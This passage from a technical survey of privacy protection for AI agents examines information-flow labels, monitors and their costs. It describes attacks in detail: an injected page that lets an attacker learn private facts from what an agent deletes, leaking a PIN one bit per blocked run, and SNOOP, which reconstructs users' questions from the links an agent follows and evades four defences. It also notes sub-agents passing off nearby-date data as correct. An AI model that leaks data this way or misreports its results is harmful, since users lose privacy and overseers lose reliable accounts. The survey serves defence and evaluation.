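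On this view, whether a document may be released depends on the purpose as well as the recipient. The doctor's letter may properly go to the insurer to support a claim, but sending it to the same insurer when the patient asks for a quote on life cover could be a violation. A label that only lists permitted readers can't distinguish the two cases, so it must allow both or block both. General competence doesn't give an agent the judgement to distinguish them either. *Capable but Careless* found that leak rates differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that were about equally good at completing tasks.

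A developer could add purposes to labels, so that the insurer may read the letter "for claims". The software would then have to know the purpose of each call. If a model infers the purpose from the conversation, anyone who can write into the conversation can suggest one.

Shim and colleagues argue against relying on the agent's judgement because a model that enforces privacy by interpreting text can be manipulated by an attacker who helped write that text. In one attack, Emily shares a page that mixes true and invented entries about Mark's health and asks Jane's agent to delete the ones that don't match its records. The agent treats this as routine tidying and writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves show Emily which ones are true.

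FLOWSEAL's separate release check excludes most of Emily's influence, but also most of the context, so it can detect whether the output reveals Mark's diagnosis but not whether Emily has a good reason to know it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem, because much of the relevant context exists outside the attacker's messages. A company directory can confirm who the recipient is, a claims system can show that the patient has opened a claim, and the user's request states what she wants. A release check can safely use all of these, but it shouldn't accept an outsider's own account of who he is or why he needs the data. Sometimes that account is the only evidence. If someone writes that he is an emergency doctor and needs the patient's allergy list, either refusing or agreeing could be dangerous, so a person has to confirm the request another way, such as by phoning the hospital.

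### What developers can decide in advance

A developer can decide in advance to allow a release when trusted sources establish the recipient and the purpose, and when the data has a form that software can check. Free text usually doesn't have such a form, and whether sharing is excessive usually depends on the purpose.

| Release | What a rule can settle in advance | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
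| A private key to an outside address | Always refuse | Nothing |
| Free times on Friday to a client | Release only times that match the calendar | Nothing, if the number of queries has a limit |
| The doctor's letter to the insurer | Allow the letter the patient chose, once, for an open claim | Whether the letter contains unrelated facts |
| The Project X summary to the manager | The recipient and the topic | Whether this text reveals anything else |
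| A volunteer's addiction history to a food bank coordinator | Nothing, if the coordinator may open the file | Whether she needs it for this task |
| An allergy list to someone claiming to be a doctor | Refuse until someone confirms the request | Who is asking, and why |

For the letter and the summary, a model can compare the text with the user's request and flag anything that seems out of place. The user can then review the recipient and the exact text before deciding whether to send it. Asking the user to approve a specific message is more useful than asking whether the agent may send email, and the user has fewer questions to answer because rules cover keys and calendar times.

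## What can an observer learn from the agent's behaviour alone?

A user who approves the exact text of a message controls what the recipient reads, but an agent can also reveal private information through what it does. Dana, for example, could guess from a meeting invitation that she was on the redundancy list. An agent can also leak information without sending a message. If it finds the user's name on the list and then opens a public website's page on redundancy pay, anyone who can read the website's logs can guess that the user is on the list.

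This problem is much older than AI agents. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of how to run someone else's program on private data and be sure that none of the data reaches anyone else. Blocking the program's messages isn't enough, because the program can also signal through "covert channels", Lampson's term for things not meant for communication, such as the load it puts on a shared computer.

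An outsider may see which pages an agent opens, how many requests it makes, in what order and how quickly, or whether it stops halfway through a task. Information that leaks through the choice of action is an implicit flow, while timing and order are side channels. Costa and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker may see some tool calls and their effects, such as a web search that changes a site's visitor statistics.

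### Where the outsider is watching

How much an outsider learns depends on which parts of the agent's work they can see. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared what an outsider could learn from different parts in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. They put private data in an agent's memory, in a document store and behind a tool, then sent 30 queries designed to extract it. They ran each test five times with each of five models.

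| What the outsider could see | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or actions based on memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| The arguments of a tool call | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| A tool's result, repeated to the outsider | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The ranges show the differences between models, but results for a single model also depended on the channel. GPT-4o leaked something through tool arguments in 99.3% of attempts and everything in 48.7%. It leaked everything in every attempt through repeated tool results.

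Most of the leaks through tools happened because the attacker asked for the data. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests from their tool prompts, the agents leaked something in at most 6.7% of attempts. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found leaks in 100. In 12 of those, the private information appeared only in reworded form, so a check for exact copies would have missed it.

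The percentages are weak evidence about real products. The document store held only five items, and three of the models leaked something in exactly 80% of attempts in every repetition, which suggests that the same few prompts failed each time. The study also covered only channels that carry content, so it didn't measure what someone could learn from the timing or order of an agent's requests.

### Signals without content

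In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured six signals of this kind. An agent researching a question arrived at a page with four references, one of which matched what it was looking for. The researchers tried to identify the matching reference using only the requests that reached their own server.

Identifying one of four references takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The order of m requests can carry up to log₂ m! bits, which is about 2.6 bits for three requests and 21.8 for ten. In practice, mistakes reduce these amounts. If a signal has k equally likely values, the observer is right with probability p, and mistakes fall evenly on the other values, then the signal conveys

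log₂ k − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1) bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The last column of the table applies this formula to the measured accuracy.

| Signal | Trials that produced a signal | Reference identified correctly | Estimated bits, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent follows | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.57 |
| Whether a request arrives, over two rounds | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.35 |
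| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.75 |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 |
| How much of a file it fetches | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.45 |
| How long it waits | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.37 |

All six signals allowed better guesses than chance, which would be right 25% of the time. Timing was the weakest because network delays vary. Order was less informative when agents fetched several pages at once, and counts were less informative when software reused a saved copy of a page.

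Someone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider, sees more than the owner of a single website does. Encryption hides the words in the traffic but not the size, direction and timing of the packets. Liang and colleagues tested AgentPrint, an earlier attack that analyses these patterns in the traffic between a user and an agent in the cloud. It picked the right broad category for 43% of single questions but only 16% of conversations.

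The choice of link was the strongest signal, but offering more links at once didn't help the observer. With 16 distinct links instead of four, accuracy fell to 50%. By the formula above, the 16-link page conveyed about 1.05 bits, less than the four-link page. An observer therefore learns more by offering a few clearly different links on each of several successive pages.

### Whether a run was blocked

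When a security check stops a run, the stop itself can reveal one bit about a secret. LLMbda's guarantee allows this leak, and Garby and colleagues note that most information-flow systems do too.

A run that leaks at most one bit is often harmless, but repeated runs can reveal the whole secret. Suppose a four-digit PIN is stored as a binary number. A program tests one bit of it, and the policy blocks the program only if that bit is 1. Each later run tests the next bit. Fourteen runs are enough to identify any of the 10,000 possible PINs, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

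Garby and colleagues trace the problem with CaMeL's retries to an ordinary Python loop that runs outside the interpreter and that nothing tracks. Each new attempt starts with a clean record, even though secret data may have caused the retry. CaMeL's developers recognised the problem and censor the error messages passed between attempts. This reduces what a message can reveal, but it can't hide that the attempt failed, and it comes with no formal guarantee.

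Like the flaw with skipped assignments, this matters mainly if the planner is hostile or an attacker can restart the agent with programs they choose.

The direct remedy is to put the retry loop inside the part of the system that tracks labels, so that when a secret causes a failure, the next attempt inherits the secret's label. But then one failed attempt can leave the agent unable to take any public action. Garby and colleagues avoid this by having their agent write and correct its program on artificial data, where a failure reveals nothing about the user. The agent sees the real data only once the program works. This also prevents a retry from repeating a real action, such as a payment. However, the agent can't learn from errors that appear only with real data, and runs on artificial data don't raise information-flow errors at all.

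A developer can also limit the number of attempts. If an observer learns only whether each run was blocked, R runs reveal at most R bits. With a limit of five runs, the observer could narrow 10,000 possible PINs to about 313. As with the limit on short answers, the developer has to count attempts on the same secret across tasks.

### Reconstructing a question from the links an agent follows

Web browsing allows the same kind of repetition without any blocked runs. In SNOOP, an attack that Liang and colleagues built, the attacker adds one link, such as "For additional references, see …", to a page that the agent will visit. The link leads to the attacker's own site. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked and can't see the agent's visits to other sites.

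In the researchers' example, a user asks why flu can be more deadly than COVID-19 among children. The attacker's first page offers references on clinical outcomes and on biological mechanisms, and the agent follows the one on mechanisms. The next page offers immune response and pathogenesis (how a disease develops), and the agent chooses immune response. The attacker now knows that the question involves the biology of an immune response. SNOOP continues from broad subjects to narrow ones, tries again when the agent doesn't follow a link, and finally has a language model reconstruct the question from the agent's path.

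The researchers tested four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), running each on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They gave the agents 500 questions from the StackExchange forums, on subjects such as debt, immigration and mental health, and 378 turns from conversations with 26 personas. Each persona had a written profile, so the researchers could also check how much of it SNOOP recovered. The agents browsed saved copies of about 42,000 web pages, 2,600 of which contained the attacker's link.

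To score a reconstructed question, the researchers compared its concepts with up to five main concepts from the original. An exact match counted as 1 and a closely related broader or narrower concept as 0.5. Precision is the share of the attacker's concepts that are right, and recall is the share of the true concepts that the attacker found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

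The F1 score is 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either is low, so an attacker can't score well by listing every possible topic. In one example, the attacker correctly recovers diet, exercise, insulin resistance and blood glucose, but gets only half a point for "endocrine disease" because the correct topic is "type 2 diabetes". Precision and recall are both 4.5 out of 5, which gives an F1 of 0.90.

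| Agent | Questions that gave a usable path | F1, forum questions | F1, conversation turns | F1, user profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The F1 scores for forum questions and conversation turns leave out runs in which the attacker got no usable path. When the researchers counted those runs as zero for Codex with GPT-5.5, the scores were still 0.81 for questions and 0.80 for turns. SNOOP was less successful at identifying what the user wanted to do with the information, such as compare options or get a recommendation. It picked the correct purpose out of six for 70% of questions and 65% of turns.

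The researchers tested whether the language model could produce plausible questions without learning much from the links. F1 fell to about 0.10 when they replaced the agent's real choices with random ones, and was 0.13 or less when they gave the model only the broad subject area. The agent's choices therefore supplied most of the information.

A few clicks can reveal a lot. Each choice among four pages carries at most 2 bits, so six choices carry at most 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096 possibilities. SNOOP needed about 6.5 probes per forum question. Concepts also tend to occur together, so once the clicks reveal that a question is about types of debt, a model can reasonably predict that it involves bonds and loans.

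The channel can't easily leak a password. A random 15-character password contains nearly 100 bits, so leaking it would take about 50 choices among four pages, even if every choice conveyed the maximum two bits. An agent looking for medical references also has no reason to choose links according to the characters of a password. The attack is better suited to finding out what someone is asking about, which can itself be sensitive. SNOOP did well on some of the most private subjects, with an F1 of 0.93 for forum questions about finance and 0.89 for conversations about health.

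The profile scores deserve more caution. Codex's profile recall was 1.00, which would mean its choices revealed every fact the researchers scored. But the profiles include details such as a user's age, which a choice of links seems unlikely to reveal so reliably. To build a profile, a real attacker would also have to recognise that several visits came from the same user's agent.

The test favoured the attacker in another way, because the researchers had watched where the agents went in trial runs and added links to pages the agents visited early. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the right people's agents read, so the share of questions that gave a usable path would probably be much lower. But a user whose agent did follow the link would have little reason to notice the attack. In runs with Codex and GPT-5.5, the agent's answers under attack covered 87% of the concepts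 in the forum's accepted answers, compared with 93% without an attack.

### Why labels and monitors both missed it

Liang and colleagues repeated the attack against four defences:

| Defence | How it works | F1, forum questions | F1, user profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Firewalls | Filters tool results and outgoing requests | 0.88 | 0.77 |
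| Task Shield | Scores whether each call helps with the task | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| FIDES | Checks labels before outgoing calls | 0.87 | 0.77 |

None of the defences lowered F1 by more than 0.03. They reduced the share of runs with a usable path by at most seven percentage points.

The defences that inspect text had nothing to detect, because the attacker's pages don't tell the agent to send private data and the agent's requests contain only an address that the attacker supplied. Task Shield checks whether a call contributes to the user's task, and opening a relevant reference does. A monitor that examined the whole visit might detect a site that keeps sorting its reader into narrower topics, but the researchers didn't test one.

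In the FIDES test, the researchers labelled the user's question confidential. Under a strict permitted-flow check, any request the model wrote after reading the question would carry the same label, so the software would refuse to send it to a public website. But the agents went on browsing almost as before, so the policy in the test must have been looser. The test therefore shows that FIDES doesn't stop this leak under a policy that lets a research agent do its job, but it leaves open whether information-flow control can stop it.

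The strict policy would also block every legitimate search. Costa and colleagues accepted explicit secrecy, a weaker property, to avoid this kind of restriction, and they argue that it is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. SNOOP gets around explicit secrecy because it copies nothing and only observes which action the agent takes. Noninterference would require someone to authorise each visit, but a user could hardly judge such a request, since each page looks like a reasonable source.

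Restricting which pages the agent may visit could help more. If it may visit only approved sites, the attacker has to control one of them. OpenAI lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found it. That rule would probably block pages that SNOOP creates during the visit, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had published a fixed set of pages beforehand. A developer could also limit how many pages the agent opens on an unfamiliar site. With four links per page, two choices reveal at most 4 bits, though an attacker with several sites could get around the limit.

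### Fetching more pages than the agent needs

The researchers' own defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), tries to make the agent's visible requests independent of the user's private information. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent reaches a page, the software downloads everything the page links to, within a fixed budget, whatever the user asked.
2. The agent reads and chooses among the saved copies, so the website can't see which ones it opens.
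3. If the agent needs something that isn't saved, the software fetches it together with randomly chosen pages, in random order.

In the flu example, the attacker's server would receive requests for both clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms. The attacker couldn't tell from these requests which of the two the agent went on to read.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum questions, no defence | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
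| Forum questions, SOR | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| User profiles, no defence | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| User profiles, SOR | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

(The researchers averaged F1 over individual cases, so it doesn't follow exactly from the average precision and recall.)

SOR works by adding wrong answers to the attacker's list. Recall barely changed for forum questions and rose for profiles, so the list still contained the true topics among many false ones. About three in ten of the concepts the attacker recovered were right. If even a suspicion about one of the topics could harm the user, as with a serious illness, SOR protects them much less than an F1 of 0.39 might suggest. That F1 is also well above the score of about 0.10 that random choices gave in the earlier test with Codex.

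The main drawback is extra traffic. For forum questions, the average number of pages fetched rose from 6.5 to 27.9. The model processed about 31,300 tokens per question instead of 23,800, and its running time increased from 224 to 285 seconds. The researchers didn't report whether the answers remained as good. Downloading every link can also have side effects, since some addresses cancel a subscription or confirm a request as soon as anyone opens them.

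The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about SOR and adapted to it. Such an attacker could compare several sessions, because a user's real interests recur while the random pages change. Suppose, for illustration, that a real interest shows up in 90% of sessions and a particular false one in 30%. Over five sessions, the real interest has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of appearing every time, compared with 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% for the false one. Reusing the same false topics would make this comparison harder, but the agent would have to remember them for each user.

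SOR also can't hide why the agent came to a page. If the user asks about a rare disease and the agent opens a site devoted to it, the site's owner learns the subject from the first request, before the software has fetched any other page.

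## What does each approach cost in completed tasks, approvals and money?

Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval hides an agent's interests by fetching about four times as many pages. Label checks and monitors can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work or make it interrupt the user for approval, and their extra model calls take time and money.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most published figures on completed tasks come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel service and a bank. Peters-Gill and colleagues list 40 user tasks in the office workspace, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking, for a total of 97. The benchmark also has 35 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send the attacker money. An attack hides instructions for one of these goals in data the agent reads while working on a user's task. Pairing every user task with every goal in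 the same application gives 949 attacked tasks. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo comes without labels, so each research team has to add its own. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. A developer protecting a real mailbox wouldn't have a list of attacks to work from and would probably have to mark more data as untrusted. In their tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data from the planner, not confidential data. The results therefore mostly measure the drawbacks of keeping strangers' text from steering the agent, and only partly those of protecting secrets.

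### Completed tasks under fixed rules

Costa and colleagues published the first detailed figures for FIDES in 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Simple agent, label checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
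| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With checks on for both, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the simple agent. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the advantage was 16 points. With GPT-4o, FIDES had no such advantage on travel tasks. The checks let many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data goes to the wrong person, so they didn't lower the simple agent's completion rate. FIDES still had to work with hidden variables, which GPT-4o often used badly.

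Hiding data reduces task completion even when nothing checks the calls. Costa and colleagues measured a drop of 6.3 points with o1, the figure given in their summary, and 23.7 points with GPT-4o. The drop with GPT-4o was larger because the model confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model for information it needed.

Defences of this kind look much worse when compared with an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% on AgentDojo. The table above gives a similar result if every task counts equally, with completion falling from about 82% for the simple agent without checks to 52% for FIDES with checks.

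CaMeL shows a similar drop. In 2026, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and compared it with an agent they had written in LLMbda.

| Agent | Runs completed with GPT-5.2 | Runs completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| LLMbda agent, checks always on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

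CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks with its policies turned on, while the LLMbda agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without them. But the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its plans may mark untrusted data as trusted. The test therefore doesn't show that LLMbda can enforce the same rules and still complete more tasks than CaMeL. The test also used only 16 different tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's completion rate with policies is wide, from about 11% to 64%.

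Girrens and Wang found that label checks cut their agent's completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0% on the standard version of AgentDojo. The software stopped about 53% of runs at a label check, typically because the plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that needed trusted input. Of 949 attacks, the checks stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded. The rest failed because the agent planned before it read any data. The checks therefore added little protection on this benchmark relative to the number of tasks lost, though stronger attacks could change that balance.

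Some of the lost tasks arguably should fail. Zhou and colleagues, quoted by Garby and colleagues, observed that many of the Slack tasks need information flows that no secure policy would allow. AgentDojo counts it as a failure when an agent refuses to pay a bill from a file that a stranger could have edited, but a bank's customer might want the agent to refuse, or at least to ask first.

### Counting approvals

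In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues argued that these comparisons are unfair to defended agents. When a defended agent's call is blocked, it gets no human help and fails the task, while the undefended agent sends mail and makes payments without approval. No careful company would let an agent do that. GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, for example, can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. If a person has to approve every consequential call, the undefended agent's high completion rate depends on a lot of human work that the benchmark doesn't count.

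Their alternative is to hold every agent to the same standard of security and count how often it needs a person. Let vᵢ be the number of calls in task i that don't satisfy the policy and therefore need approval. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures over n tasks:

- The approval load is the sum of vᵢ over the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most k approvals, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ ≤ k.

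Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes two without approval, one with a single approval and one with three, and fails the last. Its approval load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 2/5, TCR@1 is 3/5, and the rate with unlimited approvals is 4/5. In these terms, earlier studies compared TCR@0 for the defended agent with the unlimited-approval rate for the undefended one.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES designed to do well on these measures. Its planner can see the labels and policies. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and which calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. The next table gives the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the approval load per completed task.

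| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With no limit | Approval load | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 | 0.80 |
| Simple agent with labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 | 0.53 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 | 0.24 |

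In this comparison, the simple agent completed the same share of tasks with and without labels. Labels removed a third of the approval questions, because the software asked only about calls that broke a rule.

The differences depend heavily on how many approvals the user will give. PRUDENTIA's lead over the simple agent with labels was 23.6 points with no approvals and 7.3 points with one approval per task. The more elaborate design therefore adds much less for a user who is at the screen to answer questions than for one whose agent runs overnight.

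The approval load counts only completed tasks, so it can make an agent that fails the harder ones look better than it is. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of only 7.8, but with unlimited approvals it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the simple agent. Both measures also assume that the person approves every harmless call and rejects every harmful one, which Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests people don't do. Fewer questions might make people more careful with each one, though this study didn't test that. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. If a company also wants a person to catch the agent's misunderstandings, it still has to ask for approval when the labels allow a call.

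Other systems try to help the agent finish its task after a blocked call. *APPA* (2026) replaces the usual refusal with guidance that helps the agent continue within the policy. It completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks on a security benchmark and a set of simulated company workflows, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a different kind of permission check on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simulated person approved calls that the software had blocked only for lack of approval. Even with these approvals, the checks lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

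### Browser agents

Browsers are harder to control than mail or calendar tools because a single tool, such as "click", can open a menu or place an order. WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, has 48 test cases on a simulated GitLab and 36 on a simulated Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the attacker puts instructions in a forum post or a GitLab issue.

Kolluri and colleagues ran WASP with four models. They marked everything that users had written as untrusted and hid it from PRUDENTIA's planner.

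| | Simple agent | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, GitLab | 14.6–29.2% | 0% |
| Hijacked, Reddit | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Approvals per task | 1.00–3.65 | 0 |
| Tasks completed, GitLab | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% |
| Tasks completed, Reddit | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |

On WASP, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks than the simple agent in seven of the eight comparisons and equalled it in the other. It did better because the planted instructions often distracted the simple agent from the user's request. But WASP is about the easiest possible case for hiding data. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so the planner never had to open a variable.

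*SPIDES* (2026) is a harder test, using models from late 2026. It has 28 linked websites built for the test, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Some tasks require the agent to carry data between sites or choose its next step based on what it reads. Each site's operator labels the parts of its pages. On a shop page, for example, a customer's review is labelled untrusted, and the saved card number is labelled as readable only by the user and the shop. The software hides both from the planner until the planner requests them.

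The tests used two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). SPIDES blocked every attack, even though the test let the attacker control the output of any model that had read the attacker's text. It also had the highest completion rate with two of the five models. With the other three, the highest rate came from either the undefended agent or SOPGuard, a weaker defence that asks for approval only when data moves from one site to another.

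SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. A simulated user answered all the approval requests correctly. SPIDES probably needed more partly because it treats any click or form submission on a site where the user might have an account as potentially consequential. Once the planner has read an untrusted review, each of these actions needs approval. SOPGuard needed fewer approvals partly because it ignored attacks that stayed within one site, some of which succeeded.

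The approval count excludes the work of site operators, who have to label their pages and keep the labels correct as the pages change. The SPIDES paper compares these labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, but most sites don't have the labels today.

### Model calls and money

FIDES adds calls to a quarantined model, and PRUDENTIA adds planning steps on top. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the average cost per AgentDojo task from their logs, in US cents with GPT-4o:

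| | Banking | Slack | Travel | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with labels | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| FIDES | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| PRUDENTIA | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as the simple labelled agent, and PRUDENTIA cost 3.8 to 10.3 times as much. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs. Part of the increase comes from the long instructions and examples that teach the planner about labels. A developer could instead train the model to use labels. The researchers didn't record running times, but the number of turns is a rough guide to them. With o4-mini, an average banking task took 2.6 turns with the simple labelled agent, 3.4 with FIDES and 7.9 with PRUDENTIA.

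These amounts are small compared with the value of a person's time. If an approval takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $36 an hour, each approval costs 10 cents, more than any average in the table. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed about 0.4 fewer approvals per completed task than the simple labelled agent, which saved about 4 cents of the user's time, but it spent between 0.6 and 2.2 cents more on model calls. On those assumptions, the time saved is worth more than the extra calls, but the tasks that FIDES failed to complete would probably matter more to the user than either amount.

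*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different ways of dividing work among agents, without running any language models. With more agents, restrictive labels spread less, because one agent could read untrusted data without exposing the others to it. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents also reduced the loss of useful work. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can send messages to every other, 4 agents have 12 one-way connections and 10 agents have 90.

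### False alarms over a long task

A monitor doesn't restrict the agent's plan in advance, so most harmless tasks run exactly as they would without it. The cost comes from false alarms, which add up over a task. If a monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless calls, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode with both stages running. For a task with 30 monitored calls, that gives

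1 − 0.996³⁰ ≈ 11.3%.

If every false alarm ended the task, about 11% of harmless tasks would fail. With the first stage alone, which flags 8.5% of harmless calls, 93% would fail.

After a block, though, the agent can often find another way to do the task. If it recovers from a share c of false alarms, the failure rate becomes

1 − (1 − f(1 − c))ⁿ.

With a made-up recovery rate of 90%, the failure rate for the 30-call task drops to 1.2%. The way a product handles alarms can therefore affect task completion as much as how often they occur. The 11.3% is probably too high because it assumes that mistakes are independent, and false alarms tend to come in groups. A monitor that wrongly flags one step of a software release may also flag the next three. Fewer tasks would then have false alarms, but the agent would find those alarms harder to work around.

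Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that running the monitor may also slightly increase token use, cost and delay. Claude Almanac's *auto mode* reports that the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whichever model the user had chosen, and that its first stage produces a single token. The monitor still has to read the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls each time. At a rate of 8.5%, two or three of the 30 calls go on to auto mode's slower second stage. A release check that makes the agent rewrite messages can take longer. FLOWSEAL, for example, added 37% to the running time under attack.

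A monitor can save more time than it uses when it replaces asking a person about every command. Anthropic reports that among its business customers who adopted auto mode, users deliver about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). The monitor may be responsible for only part of this increase, because the teams and users who chose auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

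### Which tasks suffer, and whether stronger models help

Information-flow control is most burdensome when a consequential action has to depend on untrusted content, such as paying the bill in an emailed file. Plans written in advance can also continue with the wrong data. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates instead, and the main agent's program continued as if the dates were correct.

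Kolluri and colleagues' results show what a stronger model can and can't fix. The table compares the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with no approvals and with unlimited approvals.

| Model | FIDES, none | FIDES, no limit | PRUDENTIA, none | PRUDENTIA, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 64.3% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 75.7% | 59.4% | 73.2% |
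| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With FIDES, GPT-5 completed far more tasks than GPT-4o when a person could approve calls, but only 6.8 points more without approvals. GPT-5 was better at the tasks, but it still had no information about which steps would break a rule. PRUDENTIA gives its planner that information, and with GPT-5 the gap between completion with and without approvals shrank to 7.3 points. Its approval load was also 7.3, or about one approval for every eleven completed tasks. With GPT-4o, the same information made results worse, since PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES did. A planner seems to need both knowledge of the rules and enough ability to plan around them.

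Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that stronger models also lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, but they probably can't avoid the loss completely. If the policy forbids an untrusted file from determining the payee, even a highly capable agent can't pay the bill without a person's approval or an endorsement.

Monitors have trouble with different tasks. A monitor may let the agent pay the bill without asking for approval if the payment matches the user's request, although it could let a forged bill through for the same reason. It is more likely to block harmless work that looks dangerous. In the SPIDES tests, the model provider's safety classifiers blocked Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 when the undefended agent read attachments containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the confidential attachments from the main model, which helped it complete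 more tasks with Opus 5.5 than the undefended agent did. However, when the quarantined model had to analyse a phishing message, a classifier could still block it and the task failed.

A stronger agent may recover from false alarms more often, but people also give stronger agents longer jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a job with 300 monitored calls has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Even if the agent recovered from nine out of ten false alarms, about 11% of such jobs would fail. A monitor that is accurate enough for short tasks may therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate for long ones.

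## How much risk remains when rules and monitors are combined?

When label checks and a monitor are combined, a leak has to get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the share of leak attempts that succeed by multiplying the miss rates of all the layers, and points out that this holds only if the layers fail independently. For example, if label checks pass 10% of leak attempts and the monitor misses 5%, then 0.5% of attempts would succeed. Label checks and monitors may well not fail independently, because some of the leaks that label checks let through are also hard for a monitor to recognise.

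### Adding up the paths

Count as an attempt any occasion on which the agent would leak data if nothing stopped it, whether a stranger's instruction or the agent's own mistake caused it. An attempt can take one of four paths:

- Correctly labelled flow: the labels are right and no exception applies, so the rules block it.
- Wrong label: a false or missing label makes the flow look acceptable.
- Permitted release: a rule, a model or a person has approved an exception that covers more than it should.
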